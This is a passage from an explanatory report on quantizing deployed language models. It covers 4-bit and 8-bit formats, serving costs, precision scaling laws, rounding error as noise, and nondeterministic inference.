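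NVIDIA also kept attention at its original precision. Attention turns its scores into proportions between 0 and 1, most of them close to zero, so simple 4-bit rounding leaves most of its available values unused. Huang and colleagues describe a method, SageAttention3, that scales up each row of proportions before rounding it. This raised the similarity between the rounded and original proportions from 93.3 to 99.5 per cent, but they still consider 4-bit attention riskier than 4-bit multiplication by weights.

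The key-value cache needs its own quantization method because its outliers follow a pattern. In the keys, the same few positions in the list hold large numbers for token after token, while the values have no such positions. Jokar cites two methods, KIVI and KVQuant, that therefore use one scale factor for each position in the keys, shared across many tokens, and one for each token's values. DeepSeek-V4 stores most of its cache at 8 bits but uses 16 for the entries that encode a token's place in the text.

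## What does precision cost in deployed AI?

Each extra bit per weight increases the memory needed to hold a model, the data moved for each token, and the energy and circuitry needed for each multiplication. Which of these increases matters most depends on how many people the system serves at once.

### Memory, data movement and multiplication

The 1.6 trillion parameters of the larger DeepSeek-V4 model would fill 3.2 terabytes at 16 bits each, or 0.85 terabytes at MXFP4's 4.25 bits. Released models usually average between 4.25 and 16 bits per parameter because some parts stay at higher precision. NVIDIA cut its 550-billion-parameter model Nemotron 3 Ultra from 1,121 gigabytes to 352, or about five bits per parameter on average, and says this halved the hardware needed to run it.

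Storing weights at lower precision frees memory for other uses. On Hopper, its older generation of chips, NVIDIA found that 8-bit weights left too little room for multi-token prediction, a technique in which the model drafts several tokens ahead and then checks them all in a single pass. It fit only with 4-bit weights.

Second, higher precision requires moving more data. To write a token, the chip has to move the weights from its main memory to the circuits that multiply. DeepSeek-V4 uses 49 billion weights per token. Suppose a single chip serving one user could hold the whole model and read 8 terabytes a second, about the rate of a recent high-end chip.

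| Bits per weight | Data read per token | Time per token |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98 GB | 12.3 ms |
| 8 | 49 GB | 6.1 ms |
| 4.25 | 26 GB | 3.3 ms |

The user could get at most 82 tokens a second at 16 bits and about 307 at 4.25.

The arithmetic takes far less time. Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes 98 billion operations. NVIDIA's *3 Ways NVFP4 Accelerates AI Training and Inference* gives the peak rate of its Blackwell Ultra chips as 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, three times their 8-bit rate. Even at the 8-bit rate, the arithmetic for one token would take 0.02 milliseconds, about a three-hundredth of the time needed to read the weights.

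Using fewer bits speeds up only reading and multiplying, and real systems have other delays as well. *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0*, from LMSYS, the group behind the serving software SGLang, reports about 199 tokens a second for one user of the larger model on eight Blackwell chips. Each token therefore took about five milliseconds, even though the system was drafting tokens ahead. Reading the weights on eight chips in parallel would take only about half a millisecond.

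Energy use is harder to estimate. *1-Bit Wonder* (Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues, 2026) uses the memory a model needs as a rough proxy for it, because moving data often accounts for much of a chip's energy use. Lower precision also shrinks the multiplying circuits, since the work grows roughly with the square of the number of digits, as in von Neumann's estimate. A BF16 number has eight significant binary digits, including a leading 1 that isn't stored, so a product takes 64 one-digit multiplications. E4M3 has four significant digits and needs 16, while E2M1 has two and needs 4. The saving for the whole chip is smaller because it also needs circuits for exponents, scale factors and 32-bit totals.

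### Serving many users at once

Providers usually group requests to a large model into batches, so that the chip reads each weight once and uses it for every request in the batch that needs it. If the model uses all its weights for every token, the chip reads a hundredth as much weight data per token with a batch of 100 requests as it does with one.

Batching helps mixtures of experts less at first, because different users' tokens go to different experts and the chip has to read them all. Suppose a batch of 1,000 tokens uses every expert in DeepSeek-V4. Reading all 1.6 trillion weights at 16 bits would take one chip 400 milliseconds, or 0.4 milliseconds per token, compared with 12.3 without batching. At 4.25 bits, it would take 0.11 milliseconds per token. Here batching cuts the time per token about thirtyfold and quantization cuts it about fourfold, and a provider can combine the two. The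 provider would also spread the work over many chips so that users don't wait 400 milliseconds for a token.

As the batch grows, the arithmetic grows with it while the reading stays the same, and eventually the arithmetic takes longer. Maskey and colleagues estimate what happens when only the weights have fewer bits and the chip still multiplies at 16. Going from 16 bits to P bits, they expect

speedup = max(1, ν / m) / max(1, Pν / 16m)

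where m is the batch size and ν is the number of operations the chip can do in the time it takes to read one byte. On NVIDIA's L40S, a smaller chip with a ν of about 418, weights at 4.25 bits should run 3.8 times faster for batches of up to 111. The advantage then shrinks, and above 418 it disappears. In their measurements, multiplying one list of activations by a large weight matrix took 175.6 microseconds at 16 bits and 49.5 at 4.25. By a batch size of 256, the speedup had gone, although the memory saving remained.

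Beyond that point, a provider has to quantize the activations as well, so that the chip can use its faster 4-bit or 8-bit circuits. The same is true when a model processes a prompt, because it handles all the tokens together and does a lot of arithmetic for each weight it fetches. Each user has their own key-value cache, so users in a batch can't share one read of it, and in long conversations fewer bits in the cache can save more time than fewer bits in the weights.

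### What an extra four bits cost

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, runs an open benchmark called InferenceX. The firm's *GB200 NVL72* compares the cost of running DeepSeek R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, at FP4 and FP8 on one of NVIDIA's Blackwell systems. The figures below are for requests with about 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. The last column was calculated for this report from the two prices.

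| Tokens a second for each user | FP4, per million tokens | FP8, per million tokens | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | $0.049 | $0.106 | 54% |
| 120 | $0.066 | $0.154 | 57% |
| 164 | $0.156 | $0.809 | 81% |

At the lowest speed, FP8 costs 116% more than FP4, so using FP4 saves 54%. SemiAnalysis describes FP4 as "116% cheaper" at that speed and 419% cheaper at the highest, but nothing can be more than 100% cheaper.

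The gap widens because faster service requires smaller batches. At 75 tokens a second, the FP4 system handles about 1,090 requests at once and the FP8 system about 649. At 164 tokens a second, the FP4 system handles about 164 requests and the FP8 system about 27. The FP8 system is then near its maximum speed, and each read of the model's weights serves very few users.

The factor of 2.2 at the lowest speed is close to what the difference in bits alone would produce, since NVFP4 moves a little over half as much data as FP8 and this generation of chip does 4-bit arithmetic at twice its 8-bit rate. The fivefold difference at the highest speed is harder to attribute to precision, because SemiAnalysis uses the best available serving setup for each format, and those setups can differ in more than the number of bits. Multi-token prediction, for example, can matter as much as precision. *InferenceX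 v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reports that it cut the cost of DeepSeek R1 at FP4 from $0.251 to $0.057 per million tokens, a saving of 77 per cent.

SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · MI355X · Precision Comparison* reports that a million tokens on AMD's MI355X chip cost $0.49 at FP4 and $20.4 at FP8. Halving the bits can't explain a 42-fold difference. The likelier cause is poor software, since DeepSeek-V4's experts are 4-bit to begin with and engineers have little reason to tune an 8-bit version. SemiAnalysis also reports that DeepSeek-V4's performance improved a hundredfold within 26 days of its release, far more than any change of format could bring.

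Some setups use separate chips for reading prompts and for writing answers. SemiAnalysis warns in *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* that it divides the costs of these setups by only one of the two groups of chips. Comparing their costs with those of ordinary setups can therefore mislead.

The benchmark also doesn't show whether a 4-bit multiplication uses less energy than an 8-bit one. At the lowest speed, it reports 6.7 million tokens a second per megawatt for FP4 and 3.1 million for FP8, the same ratio as for throughput. Dividing throughput per chip by these figures gives 1.87 kilowatts per chip in both formats, so SemiAnalysis evidently assigns each chip a fixed amount of power. The figures therefore measure how many tokens a data centre with a given power supply can produce.

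### From 16 bits to 4

Chip designers have moved toward lower precision along with the companies that run models. NVIDIA's *NVFP4 Trains with Precision of 16-Bit and Speed and Efficiency of 4-Bit* describes inference as moving from 32 and 16 bits to FP8 and then to NVFP4. Hopper chips have circuits for multiplying 8-bit numbers, and Blackwell added circuits for 4-bit ones. NVIDIA advertises 50 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second for the next generation, Rubin, five times Blackwell's rate.

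Independent tests suggest a more modest benefit from 4-bit circuits. Blackwell Ultra's specifications make it 1.5 times as fast as Blackwell at FP4 and no faster at FP8. Patel and colleagues measured it as 1.1 times as fast at FP4 and up to 1.5 times as fast at FP8, and suggest that the newer chip's software was not yet fully optimized. In their tests, a Blackwell Ultra system running at FP4 could outperform a Hopper system running at FP8 by up to 100 times. The gap was still up to 65 times when both ran at FP8, so most of the improvement came from something other than precision.

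NVIDIA often changes several things at once in its comparisons. It reports that 512 Blackwell Ultra chips using NVFP4 completed a standard training test 1.9 times faster than 512 Blackwell chips using FP8, but the chips differed as well as the format. It also reports up to 5.9 times the throughput for Nemotron 3 Ultra compared with GLM-5.1. Both models were in 4-bit formats, so this comparison doesn't measure the benefit of using fewer bits.

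DeepSeek R1 uses 8-bit precision. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking came later with 4-bit expert weights. DeepSeek publishes V4 both as base models, which only predict text and are mostly FP8, and as finished assistants, which are the only versions with FP4 experts. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion for each token. It combines MXFP4 weights with 8-bit activations after quantization-aware training.

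By late 2026, FP4 had become the normal format for testing open models. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs* covers recent releases such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, and 32 of its 33 listed results are at FP4. Because SemiAnalysis prefers FP4 results when it has them, this shows that the models can run at FP4 on most current chips, but not how many commercial hosts use it.

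"FP4" is a loose label because it usually describes only the weights. LMSYS pairs DeepSeek-V4's 4-bit expert weights with 8-bit activations. With Nemotron 3 Ultra, the same downloaded file runs with 16-bit activations on Hopper and 4-bit activations on Blackwell. Two customers can therefore use what looks like the same quantized model and get different arithmetic, depending on which chip handles their request.

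Hosts can also change a model's format after its release. According to a model card on the sharing site Hugging Face, one version of Kimi K3 has expert weights converted from MXFP4 to NVFP4. The two formats use the same sixteen codes for individual values, so the conversion need not add error to the weights if the new scale factors can reproduce the old ones.

### What providers disclose

Some companies that host open models state their precision. Patel and colleagues discuss listings from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services, in which the host Crusoe offered DeepSeek R1 at FP8 for $5.40 per million output tokens and delivered 36 tokens a second to each user. Another host, Nebius, offered an FP4 version for $6 per million at 167 tokens a second. The 4-bit service was much faster and slightly more expensive, so a host that saves money through quantization doesn't have to charge less.

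OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't put such labels on their closed models. Patel and colleagues assert that all the top laboratories serve their models in FP4, but give no source. In August 2025, NVIDIA said it was working on 4-bit training with organizations including OpenAI, Google Cloud and Microsoft AI, and described this training as still in the research phase. OpenAI's use of MXFP4 in gpt-oss shows that it can build and release a 4-bit model, but neither this nor the work with NVIDIA shows what precision any of these organizations uses to serve its closed models.

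An outsider who notices that a service has become faster or cheaper also can't tell whether the provider cut its precision, its batch size or its profit. For example, Anthropic sells a "fast mode" for Claude Opus 4.6 that runs about 2.5 times faster for 6 to 12 times the price. Patel and colleagues explain this as the ordinary tradeoff between speed and batch size, which any provider can make without changing the model or the hardware. It is unknown whether closed providers use the same precision on every type of chip, or at busy and quiet times.

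### How many bits should a provider buy?

A company that hosts someone else's finished model can't change the number of weights, so it chooses only how many bits to give them. It should keep cutting as long as the next bit saves more than the lost quality is worth. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, estimated how quickly that loss grows. They trained small models at 16 bits, quantized them afterwards with GPTQ, and fitted the increase in prediction error as

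δ = C · (D^0.51 / N^0.34) · e^(−P/0.59)

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, P is the number of bits left, and C is a constant. Under this formula, removing one more bit multiplies the damage by about 5.4. Ten times as much training data roughly triples it, possibly because a model that has packed more information into its weights suffers more when they change. The same pattern appeared with AWQ and with simple rounding.

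Past a certain point, further training can make the quantized model worse, because the extra damage from rounding exceeds the benefit of the extra data. Kumar and colleagues calculated that at 8 bits, reaching that point would take an unreasonable amount of data. But for models trained on far more than 1,000 tokens per parameter, the effect becomes noticeable at around 5 bits and dominates below that. Developers do train small models that heavily, because small models are cheaper to serve. Llama 3 8B, for example, was trained on about 2,000 tokens per parameter.

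A company planning a new model has another option. It can give each weight fewer bits and spend the memory it saves on more weights. To compare the two, Kumar and colleagues proposed that low precision makes a model behave as if it had fewer parameters. Their formula for the effective number is

N_eff = N · (1 − e^(−P_w/γ_w)) · (1 − e^(−P_a/γ_a)) · (1 − e^(−P_kv/γ_kv))

Here P_w, P_a and P_kv are the bits used for weights, activations and the key-value cache during training. Each γ measures how sensitive that part is to low precision. The result replaces N in the standard formula for a model's loss,

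L = A · N_eff^(−α) + B · D^(−β) + E

in which A, B, E, α and β are constants fitted to the experiments.

The next table applies the fitted values to a budget large enough for one billion parameters at 16 bits. The calculation assumes that cost is proportional to parameters times bits, and includes small offsets that Kumar and colleagues fitted but left out of the printed formula.

| Bits | Parameters bought | Effective parameters, only weights rounded | Effective parameters, all three rounded |
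|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 billion | 1.00 billion | 0.99 billion |
| 8 | 2 billion | 1.86 billion | 1.66 billion |
| 4 | 4 billion | 2.79 billion | 0.76 billion |

When all three parts lose bits together, the optimum is about 7 bits, in line with the 7 to 8 that Kumar and colleagues report. They concluded that 16-bit training wastes bits and that the push to lower precision might have to stop before going below 4 bits. But the other column, where only the weights lose bits, keeps improving down to 4 bits, so even these early results favoured 4-bit weights if the activations stayed precise. Reducing only the activations to 4 bits cuts the effective number of parameters to a third, while reducing only the weights to 4 bits cuts it to 70 per cent.

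Part of that difference may come from how the experiment rounded values. Each channel of weights had its own scale factor, while a whole tensor of activations shared one. However, a separate test found activations more sensitive even when both were scaled the same way. The experiments used integers without small blocks and models of at most 1.7 billion parameters, and they measured only prediction error. Kumar and colleagues warned that their constants were unlikely to carry over to other models.

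### What later work changed

Better rounding methods have lowered the optimal precision. *QuEST* (2025) presents a training method that stays stable even with 1-bit weights and activations. When weights and activations had the same precision, 4 bits did slightly better than 3 and consistently better than anything higher. The method therefore removes most of the penalty that made 4-bit activations such a poor choice in the earlier results.

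*Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) disputes the formula itself. It finds that existing scaling laws fit floating-point formats poorly, partly because exponent and mantissa bits do different jobs. Smaller blocks let a low-precision model benefit from more training data before further data starts to hurt. It also finds that the best precision rises with the amount of computation available, whereas Kumar and colleagues had found it to be constant when a developer could freely choose both the model's size and the amount of data. (Their own formula made it rise in two other cases: when the size was fixed in advance, and when only the cost of serving mattered.)

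A developer who trains in low precision also has to decide how much of the training to do with the rounding in place. *Compute-Optimal Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) fits scaling laws at 1, 2, 4 and 6 bits to predict the best share for this low-precision stage. It measures each stage of training in tokens per byte of quantized weights.

Maskey and colleagues ran the clearest test of trading bits per parameter for more parameters within the same memory. They trained three models whose weights each took up about 7.8 gigabytes: one with 4 billion parameters at 16 bits, one with 12 billion at 4 bits, and one with 31 billion at 1 bit. The 4-bit and 1-bit formats used a set of values fitted to the weights, with a scale factor for each block of 64 weights.

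| | 4 billion, 16-bit | 12 billion, 4-bit | 31 billion, 1-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 33.2 | 50.9 | 51.6 |
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 27.9 | 48.5 | 45.3 |
| Programming (HumanEval Instruct) | 26.2 | 36.0 | 42.7 |
| Tokens a second for one user | 88.8 | 79.3 | 60.7 |

The 1-bit and 4-bit models both beat the 16-bit one on all twelve benchmarks, and the 1-bit model beat the 4-bit one on nine, often narrowly. These results fit the paper's version of the effective-parameter formula, which gives about 4.0 billion effective parameters for the 16-bit model, 8.7 billion for the 4-bit and 9.7 billion for the 1-bit. Most of the gain comes from moving from 16 bits to 4.

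Although the three models use equal memory, the 1-bit model does almost eight times as much arithmetic as the 16-bit one for every token it writes. Because all three had the same training recipe, it also took almost eight times as much arithmetic to train. With one user, the extra arithmetic makes it about a third slower. With a large batch, where arithmetic is the bottleneck, it would be at a serious disadvantage on chips that still multiply at 16 bits. Maskey and colleagues acknowledge that small batches are inefficient for many commercial services. A company running a model on a single device with limited memory has a much better reason to choose 1 bit than one serving thousands of people from a data centre.

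### The price of another bit

Precision is still very cheap for a single decision. At InferenceX's lowest speed, running a 9,000-token request at FP8 instead of FP4 costs about a twentieth of a cent more. Someone asking a model about a large investment would pay that for an answer even slightly more likely to be right. To this extent, von Neumann's claim about digital machines has held up.

A provider that moved all its traffic from FP4 to FP8 would need more than twice as many chips, or would generate less than half as many tokens on the chips it has. It could instead use that capacity for a larger model, longer conversations, faster answers or multi-token prediction. The extra bits are worthwhile only if they improve the service more than any of those would, and the comparisons of memory-matched models suggest that above 4 bits they often don't.

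This applies mainly to the billions of weights that make up most of a model. Developers tend to keep the small, sensitive parts at higher precision, which adds little to the model's size. NVIDIA could therefore leave Nemotron 3 Ultra's attention weights at 16 bits and still shrink the model to less than a third of its original size.

For the newest models, more precise weights may not be available at any price. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 to work with weights rounded to 4 bits. When the model was released, a user on Hugging Face asked whether the company would publish the 16-bit version, and another replied that in models trained this way "the 4-bit version is the model". A host can store those weights in 16 bits, but they will still have only the values that the 4-bit format allowed. The host can also raise the precision of the activations or switch to a larger model. Only the developer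 could supply more precise weights, and because of this training, they might not improve the model's answers.

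## Is rounding error a kind of noise?

Engineers often call rounding error "quantization noise", but the argument for inconsistent choice requires late noise, random error that enters while an agent combines the evidence. People use "noise" for at least five things in a language model, and some aren't random.

| What people call noise | Does the same input bring the same error? |
|---|---|
| Rounding error in the weights | Yes, every time |
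| Rounding error in the activations | Yes, if the rest of the computation is identical |
| Changes in the order of additions | Not always, because the order can depend on how many requests the server is handling |
| Stochastic rounding | No, if the system rounds afresh each time |
| Random choice of output tokens | No, unless the user turns it off |

A host stores weights that are already rounded, so their rounding errors are the same for every request. Rounding errors in the activations depend on the input. An activation may round up for one prompt and down for another, either because its value has changed or because a larger neighbouring value has raised the scale factor. Sending the same prompt again normally reproduces the same errors.

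Stochastic rounding picks at random between the two nearest allowed values, with odds set so that the average result equals the original value. If the allowed values are 0.2 and 0.4, then 0.24 becomes 0.4 a fifth of the time and 0.2 otherwise. *DeepSeek-V4* describes using it in training to round the experts' gradients (the calculated slopes) to 16 bits before the chips exchange them. A developer could also round a model's weights this way once and release them, but users would then get the same rounding errors every time.

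The last kind of randomness comes from how a model picks its words. The model gives every possible next token a score, and software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks lower-scoring tokens. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the highest-scoring one.

### The uniform-error model

Suppose the allowed values are evenly spaced, Δ apart. Rounding to the nearest one leaves an error e between −Δ/2 and Δ/2. If every error in that range is equally likely, the average error is zero, and the variance (the average squared error) is

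(1/Δ) · ∫ e² de = (1/Δ) · 2(Δ/2)³/3 = Δ²/12

where the integral runs from −Δ/2 to Δ/2. With b bits spread evenly over a range R, the step is about R/2^b, so

variance ≈ (R²/12) · 4^(−b)

*Adaptive Quantization for Deep Neural Network* (2017) shows that removing a bit doubles the quantization step and quadruples the variance of the rounding error. Going from 8 bits to 4 multiplies the variance by 256 and the typical error by 16.

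A layer adds up thousands of these errors, each multiplied by an activation. If the errors are independent, the variance of the layer's output error is Δ²/12 times the sum of the squared activations. For stochastic rounding, *Model compression via distillation and quantization* (2018) proves that the summed error approaches a bell curve as the number of weights grows. This shape matters because the distorted values that Juechems and colleagues found worthwhile depend on roughly bell-shaped error.

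Modeling rounding error as noise can predict average accuracy well. *Dynamic Precision Analog Computing for Neural Networks* (2021) uses this model to compare rounding with the thermal noise in analog chips, which is random. The paper finds the number of bits at which the two have the same variance, then runs ResNet50, an image-recognition network, once with thermal noise and once with the equivalent rounding. The accuracies were close, even though the errors had different distributions. This supports von Neumann's view that rounding affects a digital machine much as noise affects an analog one.

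Following a 1948 result by Bennett, *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the formula holds when there are many allowed values and the weights are spread almost evenly within each step. Engineers can also treat the error as independent of the original number under a condition due to Widrow, which *8-bit Numerical Formats for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) applies. The condition is roughly that the distribution of the numbers has no features finer than one step.

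Four-bit formats meet these conditions poorly. E2M1 has few values, and its steps are four times as wide at the top of its range as at the bottom, so the formula gives the largest numbers 16 times the error variance of the smallest. The error also depends on the number being rounded. If a weight rounds to zero, its error is equal and opposite to the weight. By a rough calculation, this happens to about 7 per cent of the weights in a block of 16 drawn from a bell curve. With an exact scale factor, the largest weight in the block has no error. MXFP4 can also clip its largest values, and clipping error follows a different formula.

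Even where the noise model works well, it describes the errors someone should expect before looking at the weights. Once a host has rounded a particular model's weights, each error is a fixed number.

### The averaging test

One way to tell fixed error from random error is to repeat the same judgment n times and average the answers. If b is the part of the error that repeats and σ² is the variance of the part that changes, the expected squared error of the average is

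b² + σ²/n

Repetition shrinks only the second term.

In an earlier example, a layer subtracted a weight of 0.24 from one of 0.11, which should give −0.13. An outlier in the group made both weights round to 0.2, so the result was 0, and repeating the calculation would always give 0. With stochastic rounding, a single attempt would typically be off by about 0.13, but the average of a hundred independent attempts would typically be within about 0.013 of the right answer. But the system would need the original weights to round them again for each attempt, and a host that quantizes to save memory no longer keeps them in memory.

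Repeating the same prompt doesn't average out activation errors either. Rewording the question changes the activations and therefore the errors, but any shift common to all the wordings would remain.

### A preference for pandas

Masud and Shefa (2026) found such a shift in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*. They studied subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a preference from training data that never mentions it. They told one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer pandas and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained two other copies, the students, on 7,500 of those lists. They trained two control models on lists written by a copy that had not been told to prefer pandas.

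Masud and Shefa asked each model for its favourite animal in 50 ways and averaged its probability of answering "panda". They repeated this after quantizing all the linear layers with a method called HQQ.

| Bits per weight | Two students, % panda | Controls, % panda | Condition of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 53.1, 55.8 | 17.3 | Normal |
| 8 | 56.5, 56.9 | 17.1 | Normal |
| 4 | 65.2, 71.6 | 17.5 | Fluent |
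| 3 | 12.7, 7.6 | 2.0 | Degraded |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 0 | Produces non-words |

At 4 bits, the models still answered normally, but the students' preference had grown stronger. NF4, a 4-bit format designed for bell-shaped weights, instead lowered that preference to 27.9 and 29.5 per cent. HQQ raised it to 60.9 and 66.9 per cent when it covered the same layers as NF4. The total size of the rounding errors differed by only about 4 per cent between the two methods.

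Masud and Shefa tested whether the particular errors mattered or only their size. They took HQQ's 4-bit errors, either reversed the sign of every error or shuffled the errors among the weights in each group of 64, and added them back to the 16-bit weights. They then measured the gap between a student and the controls and divided it by the same gap at 16 bits, so 1 means no change. The last column covers two students that learned the preference from text that openly mentioned pandas.

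| Errors added | Trained on numbers | Trained on panda text |
|---|---|---|
| Original errors | 1.33, 1.40 | 1.16, 1.19 |
| Signs reversed | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.72, 0.74 |
| Shuffle 1 | 0.93, 1.11 | 0.95, 0.90 |
| Shuffle 2 | 0.26, 0.22 | 0.80, 0.64 |
| Shuffle 3 | 1.52, 1.58 | 1.02, 0.92 |
| Shuffle 4 | 0.52, 0.86 | 0.98, 0.82 |

Size alone doesn't explain the differences between rows. One shuffle nearly removed the subliminal preference, and another increased it by more than half. Gaussian noise of matching size lowered the students' panda probability in all three draws, by 1 to 22 percentage points. The effect also isn't proportional to the error. If it were, reversing the signs would have produced gaps of about 0.67 and 0.60 instead of 0.90.

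This is consistent with the ResNet50 result, because average accuracy over many images depends on many errors that push in different directions, while a single preference can depend on the direction of a few. Before someone chooses a quantizer, its effect on that preference may be as hard to predict as a random draw. After the choice, the effect is a stable feature of the model, and averaging over 50 prompts doesn't remove it.

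The study covers one model, one harmless preference and only four shuffles. The preference learned from panda text was much steadier, but those students had trained for 9 steps instead of 342, and their weights had changed by a different amount. Masud and Shefa therefore can't tell whether subliminal learning or the size of the weight changes made the other preference so sensitive.

### Variation between runs

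Language models sometimes give different answers to the same prompt at a temperature of zero because computers round sums as well as stored numbers, so the order of addition can change the total. Between 1 and 2, BF16 values are about 0.0078 apart. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first gives 0.0043, which is just over half that gap, so adding it to 1 rounds up to the next value. Adding them to 1 one at a time leaves the total at 1, because each is too small to change it.

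The same request can give different results because the software splits up long sums differently depending on the batch size, or how many requests it is processing together. This changes the order in which it adds the numbers. A user can't see how busy the server is, so the variation looks random. A common explanation is instead that a graphics chip runs many calculations in parallel and adds up the results in whatever order they finish. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, disputed this. The company repeated a matrix multiplication a thousand times on one chip and got results identical to the last bit.

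The company asked a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times at a temperature of zero, and got 80 different answers. All thousand responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Each new token depends on the earlier ones, so a tiny numerical difference that changes one token can change the rest of the answer.

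Models that reason at length have more chances to diverge between setups. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models in twelve setups that differed in the type of chip, the number of chips and the batch size, always selecting the top-scoring token. For one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, accuracy on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition maths problems, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points at BF16, or nearly three problems, and zero at 32 bits. In one case, the model gave "have" a probability of 46.65 per cent and "know" 46.64 per cent, but in another setup "know" had the higher probability.

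Yuan and colleagues also built a system that stores weights at 16 bits but does all its arithmetic at 32 bits. This greatly reduces the variation between setups without making the stored weights more precise, so the two kinds of error have separate remedies.

Coarse rounding of activations can amplify the small numerical differences caused by batching. If the allowed values are 0.1 apart, 0.2499 rounds to 0.2 and 0.2501 rounds to 0.3, so a gap of 0.0002 becomes 0.1. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) tested this with LLM.int8(), a method that rounds activations to 8-bit integers. Rerunning an identical batch changed none of the models' choices on 500 test items, but rearranging the batch changed up to 5.8 per cent of them, even without the method's special treatment of outliers, which depends on the whole batch. With NF4, which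 rounds only the weights, rearranging the batch changed at most 0.4 per cent.

True randomness on a single chip is rarer. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that some integer-quantized models gave varying results even under identical conditions, and traced the cause to particular kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the chip. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model gave repeatable results with AWQ, and also with GPTQ once the testers switched to a different kernel. The randomness therefore came from the software, not the number of bits. Two kernels can also give different results even when each one's results are repeatable, a problem that *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) addresses. A provider that uses several types of chip could then give two users different answers to the same prompt without any randomness.

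A batch-invariant kernel removes the variation by adding numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab used such kernels, all thousand answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, though the lab had put little effort into optimizing the new kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) built on the same approach. *CoRun* (2026) avoids most of the slowdown by padding batches to a fixed shape. This works because most ordinary kernels give a token the same result wherever it sits in a batch of that shape.

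DeepSeek built batch-invariant kernels for V4 and reports "minimal performance overhead". Its matrix multiplication matches or beats the performance of the usual method in most major scenarios. The company wanted identical results in training and in use, partly to make problems easier to debug. If other providers see similar results, they can remove this kind of noise with very little overhead and without using more bits.

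### The gain test

If the error has a fixed size, multiplying every value by the same number (raising the gain) would make selective integration unnecessary. For example, a system that rounds to whole numbers turns both 4.6 and 5.4 into 5. Multiplying them by ten first gives 46 and 54, which stay distinct after rounding.

But most quantized systems set the step from the largest value in the group. Suppose the two numbers share an E2M1 block with a 60. The scale factor is 10, and both numbers come back as 5. Multiplying everything by ten raises the scale factor to 100, and both come back as 50. In general, if k is the gain and s is the original scale factor,

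round(kx / ks) = round(x / s)

so the codes don't change, and the error grows as fast as the values. Using 8-bit integers instead reduces the step to about 0.47, and the numbers come back as 4.7 and 5.2. In this case only more bits keep them apart.

*Same, Same But Different* (2019) makes the related point that, across a whole tensor, one or two channels with extreme values determine the rounding noise for all the others. AWQ avoids this by scaling up only selected channels.

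Ordinary floating-point arithmetic behaves much the same way because it keeps a fixed number of significant digits. With three digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 comes to 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. If both numbers are ten times larger, so is the error, so gain helps only near the limits of a format's range. Huang and colleagues explain that SageAttention3's scaling of attention proportions works because it fills the range that the 4-bit values and their 8-bit scale factors can cover together. The method also stores an extra 32-bit factor for each row, so it too uses a few more bits.

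Gain does work on the random choice of tokens. For two tokens with scores z₁ and z₂, the probability of choosing the first at temperature T is

1 / (1 + e^(−(z₁ − z₂)/T))

This is the choice rule Juechems and colleagues used, with temperature in place of their late noise σ. Halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling both scores, and it takes no extra bits.

### When error helps a model explore

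Random variation can help in reinforcement learning, because a model has to try different answers to find which ones earn a reward. *QeRL* (2025), by researchers at NVIDIA and several universities, reports that rounding a model's weights to 4 bits flattened its token probabilities, so it tried a wider range of answers. The researchers froze the rounded weights and trained a small set of additional ones.

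QeRL describes the rounding error as "static and deterministic". Because the error can't vary as training progresses, it is of limited use for exploration. The method therefore adds fresh Gaussian noise on each pass through the model and reduces that noise over time.

| Main weights during training | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 76.1 | 88.1 |
| NF4 | 76.1 | 85.0 |
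| MXFP4 | 73.4 | 86.4 |
| NVFP4 | 83.3 | 88.5 |
| NVFP4 with fresh noise | 83.7 | 90.8 |

In these scores, NVFP4 was the only 4-bit format that outperformed 16 bits, although the paper claims that 4-bit models did so consistently. On a harder set of problems, a 32-billion-parameter model averaged 42.2 at 16 bits, 41.4 with NVFP4 and 45.6 with fresh noise added. The benefit for this model, the largest, came from the noise the researchers deliberately added. On the same problems, fresh noise slightly lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average, from 37.0 to 36.4.

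Rounding doesn't always flatten the probabilities either. Masud and Shefa used the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as QeRL and found that NF4 made its first-word answers more varied, while HQQ made them slightly less varied.

Other studies found that rounding can disrupt learning. *QaRL* (2026) reports that training becomes unstable when a 4-bit or 8-bit copy generates the answers but a full-precision copy learns from them, and that long answers tend to become repetitive and garbled. QeRL avoids much of this mismatch by using the same rounded weights for both jobs. In *BitRL* (2026), which studied weights with only three possible values, rounding increased the variety of the model's choices by 11 per cent but kept the model from settling on a consistent policy. The paper calls the rounding error "irreducible noise", although its analysis treats it as a fixed bias.

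### Late noise or a different model?

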